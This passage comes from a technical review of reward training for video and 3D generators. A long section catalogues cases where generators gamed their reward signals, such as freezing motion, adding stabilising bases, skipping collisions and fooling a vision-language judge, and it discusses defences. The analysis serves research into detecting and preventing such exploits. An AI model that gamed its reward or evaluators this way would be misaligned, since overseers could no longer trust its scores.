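weight = ( β / (density of the better score × density of the worse score) )^α,

where density measures how common a score is and β is a constant that sets the scale. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to emphasise pairs with large differences in physics. The formula actually emphasises rare scores, so two clips with nearly equal but unusual scores would also get a large weight.

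The table shows scores on VBench and VBench-2.0 for two generators, before and after tuning.

| Measure | VideoCrafter2, before | After | Wan 2.1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | 63.13 | 63.66 | 61.53 | 61.98 |
| Imaging quality | 67.22 | 67.84 | 67.28 | 67.32 |
| Amount of motion | 42.50 | 41.67 | 94.35 | 94.80 |
| Spatial relationships | 35.86 | 34.57 | 81.08 | 80.36 |
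| Mechanics | 65.63 | 67.13 | 60.87 | 62.59 |
| Motion rationality | 17.24 | 22.41 | 21.43 | 24.46 |

Physics and appearance improved together, although most of the changes are small and have no published margin of error. The paper reports no human vote on the tuned generators, so its only evidence that viewers would not mind the change is automatic scores.

### Real video as the better clip

*Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PhysHPO, a method that uses DPO pairs in which the preferred clip is real and the rejected one comes from the generator. Real footage obeys physical laws, so no one has to measure the physics in the preferred clips.

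The team started with about 433,000 captioned videos and used two vision-language models to remove anything that was not real footage. A language model then rated each caption for motion, heat and light, and the team multiplied the three ratings, which favours scenes that combine several kinds of physics. A bouncing ball rated 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 would get 0.018, while a bonfire rated 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 would get 0.24. After removing similar videos, the team kept 21,000.

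A real clip of a falling ball also differs from a generated one in its grain, lighting and camera shake. DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences, so the pair doesn't isolate physics from appearance. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by generating three clips for each caption and using the one that looks most like the real video. They also add three other comparisons:

- the real clip against a copy with its first and last two frames replaced
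- the motion in the real clip, such as its optical flow, against the motion in the generated one
- the real clip with its own caption against the same clip with a caption altered to fit the generated version

The table shows results for the generator CogVideoX-5B. PhyGenBench is a benchmark in which vision-language models judge mechanics, optics, heat and materials.

| Training | VideoPhy | PhyGenBench | VBench quality |
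|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 0.45 | 83.1 |
| Plain DPO on the selected videos | 41.3 | 0.54 | 83.3 |
| PhysHPO | 45.9 | 0.61 | 83.7 |

Raters also preferred PhysHPO to the alternatives overall and on physics, visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. The motion comparison is the closest to a separate physics signal, because optical flow contains no colour or lighting. Removing it after the caption comparison had already been removed lowered the VideoPhy score from 45.1 to 43.6. Motion therefore contributed to the improvement, but much of the gain came from other sources.

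Chen and colleagues tested whether training on real footage makes a generator worse at fantasy, using impossible requests such as a car driving through the ocean as if it were flying. A generator trained with PhysHPO followed these requests better than one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PhyGDPO*, also treat real video as the better clip, but compare it with a group of generated clips. If f measures how much more probable a clip is under the tuned generator than under the original, on a logarithmic scale, the loss is

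−log[ exp(β·f(real)) / ( exp(β·f(real)) + sum of exp(β·f(generated)) ) ].

The loss falls as the real clip gains probability relative to the whole group. Computing the full loss takes a lot of memory, so the team trains on an upper bound that needs only one generated clip at a time.

A vision-language model scores each generated clip for physics and for match to the text. The scores determine only how strongly a pair affects training, not which clip is preferred, and clips with worse scores count for more. With the published settings, a clip with the worst possible scores has about 2.2 times the influence of one with the best at the start of training. A scoring mistake can therefore give the wrong pair too much weight, but it cannot cause a clip of a floating ball to be preferred to a real clip of a falling one. This limits how much inaccurate scores can harm training, and also how much accurate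 scores can improve it.

The team applied the method to the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. Its results on *VideoPhy-2*, which counts a clip only if it scores well on both physics and match to the text, fit a test of 590 prompts:

| Training | Share that passed | Approximate number of clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.88% | 76 |
| Real clips against single generated clips | 14.58% | 86 |
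| Real clips against groups | 15.59% | 92 |
| With physics weighting | 16.27% | 96 |

The vision-language model's weighting accounts for about four of the 20 additional passes. Most of the gain came from comparing real clips with generated ones, and that comparison mixes physics with everything else that makes footage look real.

Cai and colleagues also asked 104 people which of two clips followed physical laws better. Participants chose the tuned generator over the original Wan 2.1 in 86.5% of comparisons, over Sora 2 in 67.3% and over Veo 3.1 in 64.4%. The paper reports a margin of error of no more than 2.4 percentage points, but all seven published percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 104. If each person counted once per comparison, the margin for Veo 3.1 would be about 9 percentage points, though the tuned generator would still be ahead. Participants did not rate beauty,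 and the main paper gives no aesthetic score, so the study doesn't show whether better physics made the clips more or less attractive.

### People who judge plausibility

A preference reward can also become a physics reward if raters judge only physical plausibility. *PhysMaster* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for scenes involving motion, heat and light. Annotators compared two clips made from the same picture and chose the more plausible one. About 500 labelled examples were enough to improve the generator.

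The team added a network, PhysEncoder, that extracts information from the opening picture and passes it to the video generator. They first fine-tuned both networks in the ordinary way, then applied DPO to the generator, and finally applied it to PhysEncoder alone. In the last stage, the generator still makes the clips, but training changes only the information PhysEncoder gives it.

On VideoPhy, the physics score rose from 0.29 for the original generator to 0.33 after fine-tuning and 0.40 after both rounds of DPO. The score for matching the text rose from 0.59 to 0.61 and then 0.67. Training on the annotators' choices therefore improved text matching almost as much as physics, perhaps because a clip often has to show the right event before it can look plausible. Annotators may also have favoured clips that were better in general, even though they were asked about physics.

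In a separate vote on how well clips obeyed physical laws, people chose among three versions of the generator:

| Scene | Original | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid objects | 7.8% | 25.3% | 66.9% |
| Fluids | 12.2% | 16.7% | 71.1% |

For falling objects, Ji and colleagues used a simulator instead of human votes. They made reference clips with Kubric and ranked the generated clips by how closely they matched the references. On simulated test scenes, fine-tuning halved the path error from 0.1066 to 0.0533. The two rounds of DPO then cut the remaining error by 12%, to 0.0470, which is about as large a cut as the optical-flow reward in *PISA Experiments* achieved on filmed drops. The overlap between the generated and correct outlines rose from 0.115 to 0.143.

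PhysMaster used a simulator and human judgement for separate tasks. No human votes affected the training on falling objects, so there was no preference for a floating ball for the simulator to correct. The paper doesn't report aesthetic scores for either task.

### What developers of large models disclose

NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Predict2.5, a generator intended partly for training robots, with a preference reward but no physics reward. According to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), the company used the training data to teach physics. It collected footage of events such as breaking glass, colliding balls and flowing water. It also excluded games and cartoons from the general training set and filtered that set for aesthetic quality.

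After this training, they tuned the 2-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning on VideoAlign's scores for text match, motion and visual quality. The generator made eight clips for each prompt, and GRPO compared their scores. To limit reward hacking, they kept a term in the loss for ordinary training on real clips. For clips made from text, the final version's motion score rose from −0.46 to −0.18, its visual score from −0.01 to 0.18 and its text score from 1.69 to 1.75. Human raters also preferred the tuned clips on average, whether they were made from text or from a picture.

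These results show that preference tuning can work on a generator that has already learned from many physical examples, but not whether the tuning kept, improved or damaged what the generator had learned about physics. VideoAlign's motion score is a poor measure of this, since Lian and colleagues found that its reward model performed close to chance on one test of physical plausibility and deformity.

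NVIDIA used simulators more extensively for its next generation of models, but to make training examples instead of scoring outputs. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes synthetic scenes that include rigid collisions, jointed objects, soft materials and fluids. The specialised image-to-video version then had further supervised training on selected real and synthetic clips, and the report describes no reward for this stage. Supervised training shows the generator correct motion but doesn't penalise it for mistakes. *DSO* got much better results by training on failures too, so a simulator may contribute more as a source of rewards.

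*Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* later added two physics rewards, but no preference reward, to the smaller Cosmos3-Nano. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* comes closer to training on physics and preference together, because its rewards include a vision-language model's score for physical plausibility. ByteDance based its aesthetic tuning of Seedance 2.0 on a real-or-generated test, which can penalise physical errors that evaluators notice but provides no independent check on those they miss.

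### Comparisons of separate and combined rewards

*Video-Coder* (2026) has the closest published comparison of each reward alone with both together, but its model writes programs that help a generator make a video. One reward checks whether the program runs, and the other scores the resulting video's structure, motion and camera behaviour. The PhyGenBench score was 0.64 with the execution reward alone, 0.63 with the video reward alone and 0.67 with both.

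Neither reward is a simulator's assessment of the clip, so the result does not establish how physics and preference interact, but it does show that two incomplete rewards can work better together than either does alone. According to the paper, too much emphasis on the execution reward can hide small differences in video quality and encourage programs that run but are "conservative". A physics reward that is easiest to earn by keeping objects still could have a similar effect.

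Wang and colleagues plotted five scores while varying α, the strength of their weighting for rare scores. Raising α improved aesthetic quality, mechanics and heat, but worsened imaging quality and the rendering of scenes. Two measures of appearance can therefore move in opposite directions, so the choice of measure could determine whether a physics reward seems to harm appearance. The plot does not show a trade-off between physics and preference, because the training used only physics scores throughout.

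Other evidence on appearance is also mixed. Training on *PhyMotion*'s body score improved the aesthetic scores of both generators. When Yuan and colleagues used a learned physics score to select clips, aesthetic and imaging quality tended to rise slightly. But when Hong and colleagues added a defect-spotting reward for images, realism rose and the aesthetic score fell. Training on physics and preference together could therefore improve both, or improve one at the expense of the other.

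### The missing experiment

The tools for a direct test already exist, and computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *PhyMotion*'s physics reward takes 2.8 seconds per clip but adds only 7% to training time, because the program computes it while other work continues. HPSv3, a preference model, adds 35%.

An experiment could start with identical copies of one generator and train them as follows:

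| Training | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Preference alone | Which physical errors preference tuning leaves or creates |
| Preference alone, with twice the KL penalty | The effect of weaker preference tuning |
| Physics alone | How appearance changes when nothing rewards it |
| Both, at several weights | The trade-off between physics and preference |
| Preference only for clips that pass a physics check | Whether a gate works better than a weighted sum |

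The run with twice the KL penalty is necessary because adding a physics reward can also weaken the preference reward. When the two rewards are weighted equally, preference has half its original weight, which affects preference tuning in the same way as doubling the KL penalty. Without this control, researchers might credit the simulator for an improvement in physics that came from weaker preference tuning.

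The two rewards would need to be normalised separately, because ordinary GRPO can blur the differences between combinations of rewards, as *HiPhy* (2026) notes for video. Each type of training should also be repeated with several random seeds, because many of the differences in the published experiments are small enough to be due to chance.

One group of people could choose the more attractive clip, with no mention of physics, and another could choose the more plausible one. About 780 votes, excluding ties, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55% to 45% preference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would also have to measure physical accuracy with a different method from the one used in training, and report how much the objects move. If the combined generator matched the preference-trained one in the vote on attractiveness, had as much movement and was more physically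 accurate, the simulator would have corrected errors without making the clips noticeably less attractive.

A test with 3D objects would avoid the difficulty of recovering a body from video. Developers could combine *DSO*'s drop test with human votes on pictures of the shapes. They would need to include objects for which beauty and stability conflict, such as a statue with very thin ankles or a vase with a tiny base.

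## Observed cases of generators exploiting physics rewards

Optimisation programs exploited physics simulators long before video generators existed. For *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims bred simulated animals made of jointed blocks, keeping the best performers and varying their designs. When the goal was speed on land, some grew tall and simply fell over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar cases. Some simulated swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulator added up to free energy. A program for braking aircraft as they land applied a force too large for the computer to store. The landing would have killed the pilot, but it earned a perfect score because the computer recorded the force as zero.

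The simplest way of advancing a simulation shows how twitching can increase reward. If a simulator moves each part using its old velocity, the energy of a part on a spring grows by a factor of 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows each second by about 48% for a part that swings once a second, and about 12,000-fold for one that swings five times a second.

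The twitching swimmers exploited an error in the simulator. The falling creatures fell as real tall bodies would, but their goal was incomplete because the score didn't require steps. With video, a program has to measure the motion before it can be scored, so a generator could also exploit errors in that measurement.

### Objects that slow down or vanish

Le and colleagues trained one version of their generator on the constant-acceleration equation alone, without the term that compares its visual features with those of a simulated clip. Objects in its output slowed down or disappeared.

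| Version | Average speed | Horizontal residual | Vertical residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.102 | 0.00051 | 0.00114 |
| Equation only | 0.034 | 0.00099 | 0.00033 |
| Equation and features | 0.071 | 0.00019 | 0.00051 |

The team's explanation is that a scene without motion satisfies the equation perfectly. This fits the vertical results, where speed fell by 67% and the residual by 71%, but the horizontal residual nearly doubled. Training on the equation alone cut the combined residual by 20%, compared with 57% for the full method, even though the residual was its only target. Perhaps an object that fades out creates false optical flow, and the feature term helps by keeping the object visible.

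Much of the problem did not show up in the test scores. Acceleration error improved nearly three times as much with the equation alone as with the full method. A motionless object can score better on this measure than one that falls correctly. If the picture shows 3 metres from top to bottom, a falling ball should accelerate at 3.27 picture heights per second squared, so a motionless ball has an error of 3.27. A ball that falls perfectly, but whose measured position jitters by 3 pixels in a picture 512 pixels high, has an error of about 3.7 at 16 frames per second. Averaged over all five test measures, the equation-only version improved by 8.10%, ahead of all three PISA rewards and not far behind the full method's 9.75%.

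The full method's 30% reduction in average speed could be a correction or a milder form of the same exploit. The average speed in the simulated clips would help settle this, but Le and colleagues don't report it. An average of about 0.07 would mean the original generator moved objects too fast, while about 0.10 would mean the tuned generator moves them too slowly. The velocity error doesn't distinguish these cases, because it improved with the full method but also improved slightly in the version that lost two thirds of its speed.

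Slower motion explains only part of the reduction in the full method's residual. Divided by speed, the residual still fell by 36% vertically and 46% horizontally. If the published residuals are squared values, they should be divided by speed squared, which gives reductions of 9% and 23%.

Dividing the residual by speed during training would remove the reward for slowing down, but would reward adding steady motion instead. Velocities of 2, 4 and 4 pixels per frame have a squared residual of 4 and an average speed of 3.33, so dividing by speed squared gives 0.36. Halving all three velocities leaves this ratio unchanged, but adding a steady drift of 10 pixels per frame reduces it to 0.02 without making the acceleration any more regular.

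### Bases under 3D objects

During long DPO training, the generator that Li and colleagues tuned on drop tests began to put flat bases under its objects. The simulator correctly passed these objects, because the bases did make them more stable. A figure whose centre of mass is 10 centimetres up can lean almost 27 degrees before it falls if it has a thin slab 10 centimetres wide under it, both in MuJoCo and on a real table. The exploit worked because the label recorded only whether the object stood, not whether it still matched the picture.

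The generator was trained on stored labels, so it could learn only features that separated stable shapes from unstable ones, presumably including wide bases. DPO's comparison with the original generator slowed the drift towards wide bases but did not prevent it.

To fix the problem, the team stopped training earlier, after 8,000 steps. Comparing the generated shapes with the original models had shown that the geometry was getting worse. This comparison could still miss a small base. A slab that makes up 5% of an object's surface and lies 0.02 units from the true surface on average would add only about 0.001 to a Chamfer distance of about 0.048.

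The team had no true shapes to compare against for the photographs of alarm clocks and motorcycles, and the paper gives no geometric score for them. The share of stable objects rose for both, and the paper includes randomly chosen examples, but a slightly thickened foot or kickstand would count as an improvement. Li and colleagues also noticed extra limbs on some shapes from Atlas3D, which optimises each object for stability. An extra leg can also keep an object upright, though older text-to-3D methods often produce extra limbs without any physics term.

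### Avoided collisions

Zhang and colleagues report that their plain trajectory reward led the generator to favour simple straight motion and avoid collisions. The way the reward measures distance suggests a reason. Suppose a ball should bounce away at v pixels per frame. If the generated ball stops dead instead, it is v·n pixels from the correct position after n frames. If it bounces at the right speed but in a direction that is wrong by an angle θ, the distance is

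2·v·n·sin(θ/2),

which is greater than v·n when θ is more than 60 degrees. Until the generator can predict the direction of a bounce fairly well, it can earn a higher reward by leaving the bounce out.

The remedy was to give extra weight to the collision frame and its two neighbours. This raised their share of the total weight from 7% (3 of the 44 generated frames, weighted equally) to 15%. But the true and generated paths have often only begun to separate at that point, so the extra weight may apply to small errors.

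This may be why the average offset improved by only 2.5%, while the overlap stayed at 0.64. Raising the collision weight from 3 to 5 gave an offset of 16.17 pixels, worse than the 15.41 with equal weights. The evidence that the remedy worked is mainly visual. In the published examples, the generator handles collisions correctly only when trained with the extra weight.

The average offset is a poor test of the remedy because the generator could improve its score on that measure by avoiding collisions. A better test would count how often the objects touch when they should. Zhang and colleagues do not report this, and collisions are only one of the four kinds of motion in their small test set.

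The colour changes and extra ball in other clips are side effects rather than exploits, because they do not increase the generator's reward.

### Slower people

Training on *PhyMotion*'s body score lowered VBench's measure of motion, which is roughly the share of clips with enough optical flow to count as moving. It fell from 0.631 to 0.411 for Causal Forcing, a drop of 34.9%, and from 0.928 to 0.420 for FastWan, a drop of 54.7%. Someone who stands still gets a perfect dynamic score, so the generator could have been avoiding difficult movements. In two further tests with Causal Forcing, Gemini judged whether the person performed the requested action, and three people judged the pace of 250 clips from each version.

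| Result | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Action fully performed | 13.9% | 21.5% |
| Action partly performed | 40.4% | 36.3% |
| Action not performed | 45.7% | 42.3% |
| Too fast or jittery | 10% | 4% |
| Normal pace | 88% | 87% |
| Too slow | 3% | 8% |

Complete actions became more common, which suggests that the generator didn't earn its reward mainly by avoiding actions. Some of the lost motion was unwanted jitter. A low VBench motion score also doesn't necessarily mean that little happens in the clips. The 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 scores only 0.393, below both tuned generators, yet it fully performs the action in 34.4% of clips.

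The number of slow clips rose from about 8 to 20 out of 250, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The team attributes an example of suppressed motion to reward hacking. Training most likely improved movement in general but also produced an exploit in roughly one clip in 20.

Some doubt remains because neither test included FastWan, which lost the most motion, and Gemini's judgements may contain errors. It would help to compare body scores before and after training using only clips that fully perform the action. If the scores rose by a similar amount in those clips, avoiding difficult actions could not explain the gain.

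### Fooling a judge or a measurement

A learned judge can reward the wrong motion even when the goal is clear. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to show a ball finding its way through a maze. When they used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to judge whether a clip solved the maze, the generator learned to show the ball moving smoothly along the wrong path, and these clips received high scores. Mazes involve rules about walls rather than forces, but a judge of falling or colliding objects could also mistake smooth motion for correct motion.

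The team then replaced the judge with a program that tracks the ball and compares its path with the solution:

reward = 0.3·(whole path correct) + 0.5·(share correct before the first mistake) + 0.2·(maze unchanged).

After training on this reward, the generator followed the exact path in 61.1% of regular mazes, up from 33.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The rate rose from 38.9% to 90.3% in mazes with traps but fell from 56.9% to 47.9% in irregular mazes. The reward's last term is meant to stop the generator from raising its path score by altering the maze, for example by removing walls in later frames.

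That term is weak because it measures the share of background pixels that stay the same. Removing a wall that covers 5% of the background lowers the reward by only 0.01, while a correct path can add 0.8. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the maze-unchanged score fell from 94.1% to 73.0% after training. This lowered the reward by about 0.04, but better paths raised it by about 0.09. Liu and colleagues say that the fall needs further investigation. Boxes that move correctly may account for some of it, because they also change pixels.

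Programs that reconstruct bodies can also hide errors. The standard body model used in *PhyMotion* may turn a deformed person into a plausible one, or fill in legs that the clip never shows. *PhyMotion* tests this on 50 severely distorted clips and 50 clean ones. For a random pair of one clean and one distorted clip, the physics reward scores the clean one higher 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for VBench's anatomy measure and 73.2% for VideoAlign's motion score. Most distortions therefore leave traces in the reconstructed motion. But training might amount to a long search for distortions that the software misses, and these clips did not come from such a search.

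### What a better simulator would fix

All four recent cases result mainly from incomplete goals. A still person obeys the laws of physics, and a statue on a slab is stable. When an object vanishes, the measurement is also at fault, because the flow program treats an absent object like one at rest. A more accurate simulator would not have prevented any of these exploits.

None of the four cases depends on a simulator bug like the one behind the twitching swimmers, but the methods gave the generators little opportunity to exploit one. Neither Le and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran a simulator on the generated clips. Li and colleagues used stored labels, and *PhyMotion* estimates forces with simple formulas. A generator that received new results from a full simulator after every update would have more chances to exploit bugs.

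### Defences

Requiring a minimum of motion is the obvious defence against stillness, and Tragoudaras and colleagues already do this in their Morpheus benchmark. The minimum has to suit the scene. With the equation alone, the average speed was still a third of its original value, so a rule against complete stillness would have missed many of the slow clips. A generator could also meet the requirement with jitter or a shaking camera. A check that the requested action happens is harder to satisfy this way, and *PhyMotion* suggests adding one to its reward.

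Using several scores helps only if an exploit lowers at least one of them. *PhyMotion* argues that separate kinematic, contact and dynamic scores can reveal an exploit early, because one may rise at the expense of the others. In the main experiment, all three rose while the amount of motion fell. Standing still involves no fast joint movement, sliding feet or large forces, so it can score well on all three.

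Ye and colleagues track randomly chosen points in each clip so that the generator cannot learn to make only certain points move correctly. They also keep retraining the reward model on new clips. Random points would not stop the generator from slowing everything down unless the reward also penalised slow motion.

Early stopping and a KL penalty limit how far training can move a generator toward an exploit. In one of Liu and colleagues' maze experiments, adding a KL penalty with strength 0.1 raised the share of exact paths from 62.5% to 66.7% and reduced the extra length of the paths from 6.7% to 3.7%. But someone still has to decide when to stop or how strong to make the penalty, and they can't base that decision on the reward, because it keeps rising during an exploit.

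A held-out check therefore has to measure something the exploit would damage. Acceleration error was a poor choice for Le and colleagues' experiment because it favoured motionless objects. Path error was better because it improved about three times as much with the full method as with the equation alone. Counting the clips in which the object remains visible at the end would have been simpler and more direct.

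People can find exploits that nobody thought to measure if they see enough clips. If an exploit appears in a share p of clips, the chance of finding at least one example in n random clips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires 59 clips when p is 5% and 299 when p is 1%. Reviewers also need to be asked the right questions. The tuned generator did well in *PhyMotion*'s main survey, and the slowdown appeared only when reviewers were asked about pace.

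### Whether preference can catch physics exploits

A preference reward could limit some of these exploits. People would probably notice an object that vanishes or a statue with an unwanted slab, especially if they could compare the result with the prompt or picture. The preference score must also carry enough weight, because a check can detect a change and still penalize it too little to matter, as happened with the maze reward.

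Avoided collisions would be harder for a preference model to catch. Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt for every clip, describing it only as a video of rigid body motion. This prompt doesn't indicate that the balls should collide, and a ball that rolls smoothly past another can look natural. The model could detect the error if the prompt specified the collision.

A preference reward could make slow motion worse. Raters in the *PhyMotion* study tended to favour clips with less movement, and training on VideoAlign's preference-based motion score reduced VBench's motion measure from 0.631 to 0.570. Training on physics instead reduced the amount of motion by a third, but VideoAlign's motion and visual scores both rose. Fewer visual errors may explain the higher scores, but the preference model evidently didn't penalise the slowdown enough to offset the gains from fewer errors.

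A developer could test this before combining the rewards by slowing down correct clips and scoring them with both models. If neither score falls, a generator tuned on both rewards could slow its motion without lowering either score, however the rewards are weighted. The developer would need to add a separate reward for completing the action at a natural pace.

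## Validation studies: where simulators and measurements from video are wrong

A physics reward can penalise a correct clip or reward a faulty one even when the generator has not learned to exploit it. The simulator may predict the wrong motion, or the tracking program may measure the objects' motion incorrectly. Most tests of simulators against real motion come from robotics, where robots trained in simulation later have to handle real objects.

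### A cube thrown onto a table

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre-wide acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started three simulators from the cube's real position and velocity, and tuned friction, contact stiffness and damping in each to match the recordings as closely as possible.

| Simulator | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
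|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

These errors remained after tuning, and the rotation errors varied widely from toss to toss. In Drake and Bullet, the simulated cube occasionally slid where the real one bounced, and came to rest on a different face.

A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, and none of the fitted values match it. The fitted values seem to compensate for other errors in how each simulator models contact. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) fitted six contact models to recorded impacts and also found the resulting parameters hard to interpret physically. Using a measured friction value in a simulator therefore doesn't guarantee the best prediction.

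A wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well, so exact tuning was not critical. For a two-legged robot landing from a jump, Drake and MuJoCo also closely reproduced the vertical velocity of the pelvis over the 50 milliseconds around impact.

### Where contact errors come from

When two rigid bodies touch, the force f between them and the speed u at which their surfaces separate should satisfy

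f ≥ 0, u ≥ 0 and f·u = 0.

Surfaces in contact can push but not pull, they cannot move into each other, and the force disappears once they separate. This rule, the Signorini condition, is hard to compute with because the force can jump from zero to any size. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the main methods in one program to see how each departs from the ideal.

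MuJoCo and Drake model contact as soft, so bodies overlap slightly and the force grows with the overlap. With Drake's best-fitting stiffness of 10,800 newtons per metre and no damping, a 0.37-kilogram cube landing on one corner at 2 metres per second would sink about 12 millimetres into the table. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, the softness in MuJoCo is meant to make the calculation easier, not to represent a material.

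Friction needs approximations too. Its upper limit should be the same in every direction along the surface, but some simulators replace this circular limit with a square one, which allows 41% more friction along the diagonals. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests, a cube that should have slid straight ahead drifted sideways. The approximation in MuJoCo and Drake avoids this but makes sliding objects hover at a height of about

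time step × friction coefficient × sliding speed.

With a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is 1 millimetre for a 2-millisecond step and 8 millimetres for a 16-millisecond step.

Bounces depend on restitution, the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed. In Acosta and colleagues' tests, Drake and Bullet made the cube bounce too little, while MuJoCo made it bounce more, but with softer and longer impacts. A small error in restitution soon causes an error in timing. If a ball lands at 4.43 metres per second, reducing restitution from 0.8 to 0.7 makes the next bounce happen 0.09 seconds earlier, which is longer than one frame of video at 16 frames per second.

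The time step matters because a simulator usually checks for contacts only once per step. At the same landing speed, the ball moves 9 millimetres in 2 milliseconds and 7 centimetres in 16, so it can be deep inside a thin wall, or past it, before the simulator detects a collision. Shorter steps reduce this problem, but the contact laws remain approximate. Acosta and colleagues saw no improvement from steps shorter than about 0.7 milliseconds.

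Collision programs also work best with convex shapes, which have no hollows. They divide other objects into convex pieces or fill in the hollows, and a filled-in mug cannot hold a ball. This affects a drop test like the one in *DSO* less, because whether an object balances on a flat floor depends only on its centre of mass and the outline around its contact points. Filling in the hollows does not change that outline.

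### The same scene in different simulators

*Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compared simulators on a task in which a robot hand had to keep hold of a capsule while its arm swung. The longest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand was 1/32 of a millisecond in Bullet, 1/4 in ODE, 2 in PhysX and 16 in MuJoCo. Every simulator held the capsule when the steps were short enough, but Erez, Tassa and Todorov wrote that with longer steps the simulators "effectively simulate a different physics model".

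Erez and colleagues develop MuJoCo. They compared each simulator with its own results at very short time steps, not with a real hand. The versions they tested are also old. PhysX, for example, at that time ignored Coriolis forces, which make an unevenly shaped object wobble as it spins.

A simulator error can cause a test to record a correct action as a failure. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which a simulated robot puts a can in a basket. In one run the robot released the can correctly, but the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step. The can flew out of the basket, and the test recorded a failure.

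The team traced such ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. Small pieces of the basket's thin wall were below this threshold, which made PhysX calculate an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects that were not touching. To remove a 21.5-millimetre overlap within one 4-millisecond step, the objects must separate at 5.4 metres per second. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, it was ejected in 91% of them in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. With a smaller threshold, one robot controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at five container tasks, up from 89.

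A drop test on generated 3D objects with thin walls could go wrong in the same way. More of the original TRELLIS shapes stood up in Isaac Gym than in MuJoCo, but we can't tell which simulator was more accurate without a success rate for printed copies.

### Comparisons with motion capture

In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) used motion capture to compare several simulators with a real robot arm. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent test of this kind in *GAUGE*. They recorded each experiment 20 times with 16 infrared cameras, measured the objects' physical properties and rebuilt 14 of the experiments in three simulators. They used default settings for everything except the measured properties, so tuning might reduce some of the simulators' errors.

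An error of 1 in the table means that the simulation differs from the average real trial by as much as a single real trial typically does.

| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Falling plastic tetrahedron | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
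| Satin, stretched | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Satin, sagging | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Satin, flung | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Soft foam, stretched | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Soft foam, twisted | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |

The team measured position for rigid objects, curvature for cloth and surface area for foam, so an error of 10 for foam isn't necessarily as serious as an error of 10 for a ball. A high error can also mean that the real trials hardly varied. For the bouncing ball, much of the error was in timing. When the comparison allowed the simulated motion to run early or late, Isaac Sim's error fell from 15.63 to 5.58.

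The simulators did especially badly on Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls in which the last ball swings out when the first one strikes. The last ball received only 20% as much momentum in Isaac Sim as in the real cradle, and 26% as much in the Newton simulator. Genesis produced no valid result. One possible reason is that the simulators resolve all the contacts at once and share the momentum among the balls, so if five balls moved off together, each would have a fifth of it.

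Wang and colleagues also asked video generators to show the cradle. In the best clip, from Wan 2.2, the outgoing ball carried 76% of the incoming momentum, compared with about 93% in reality. A reward based on either simulator would have penalised this clip for differing from the simulator, even though the clip was closer to reality.

For simpler motion, the generators' errors were much larger than the simulators'. The pendulum's period was about 10% too long in Isaac Sim and Newton but at least 73% too long in every generated clip. In the generated clips, a falling ball accelerated at no more than 1.84 metres per second squared, less than a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. Errors that large can be detected with a simulator that isn't very accurate.

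Simulated results can also be accurate on average when individual contacts are not. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated scores for 22 combinations of robot and task, including stacking, sorting and handling towels. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 14 of these combinations, adjusting the simulation to match recorded motion had reduced the average difference from 0.055 to 0.044, though the difference grew for one task.

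These scores average many attempts, and a robot that watches what it is doing can correct a small slip. A physics reward judges each clip separately, so errors that cancel out in an average can still push training in the wrong direction.

### Cloth, foam, fluids, sand and fracture

Soft materials have more properties to measure, and simulators can't always use the measurements. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each fabric resisted stretching, bending and shear, but the cloth model they used in Genesis has no separate setting for shear. Some fabrics fell outside the range that the Isaac Sim and Newton models could represent, so the team used standard values for those. As a result, the three simulators didn't model quite the same cloth from the same measurements.

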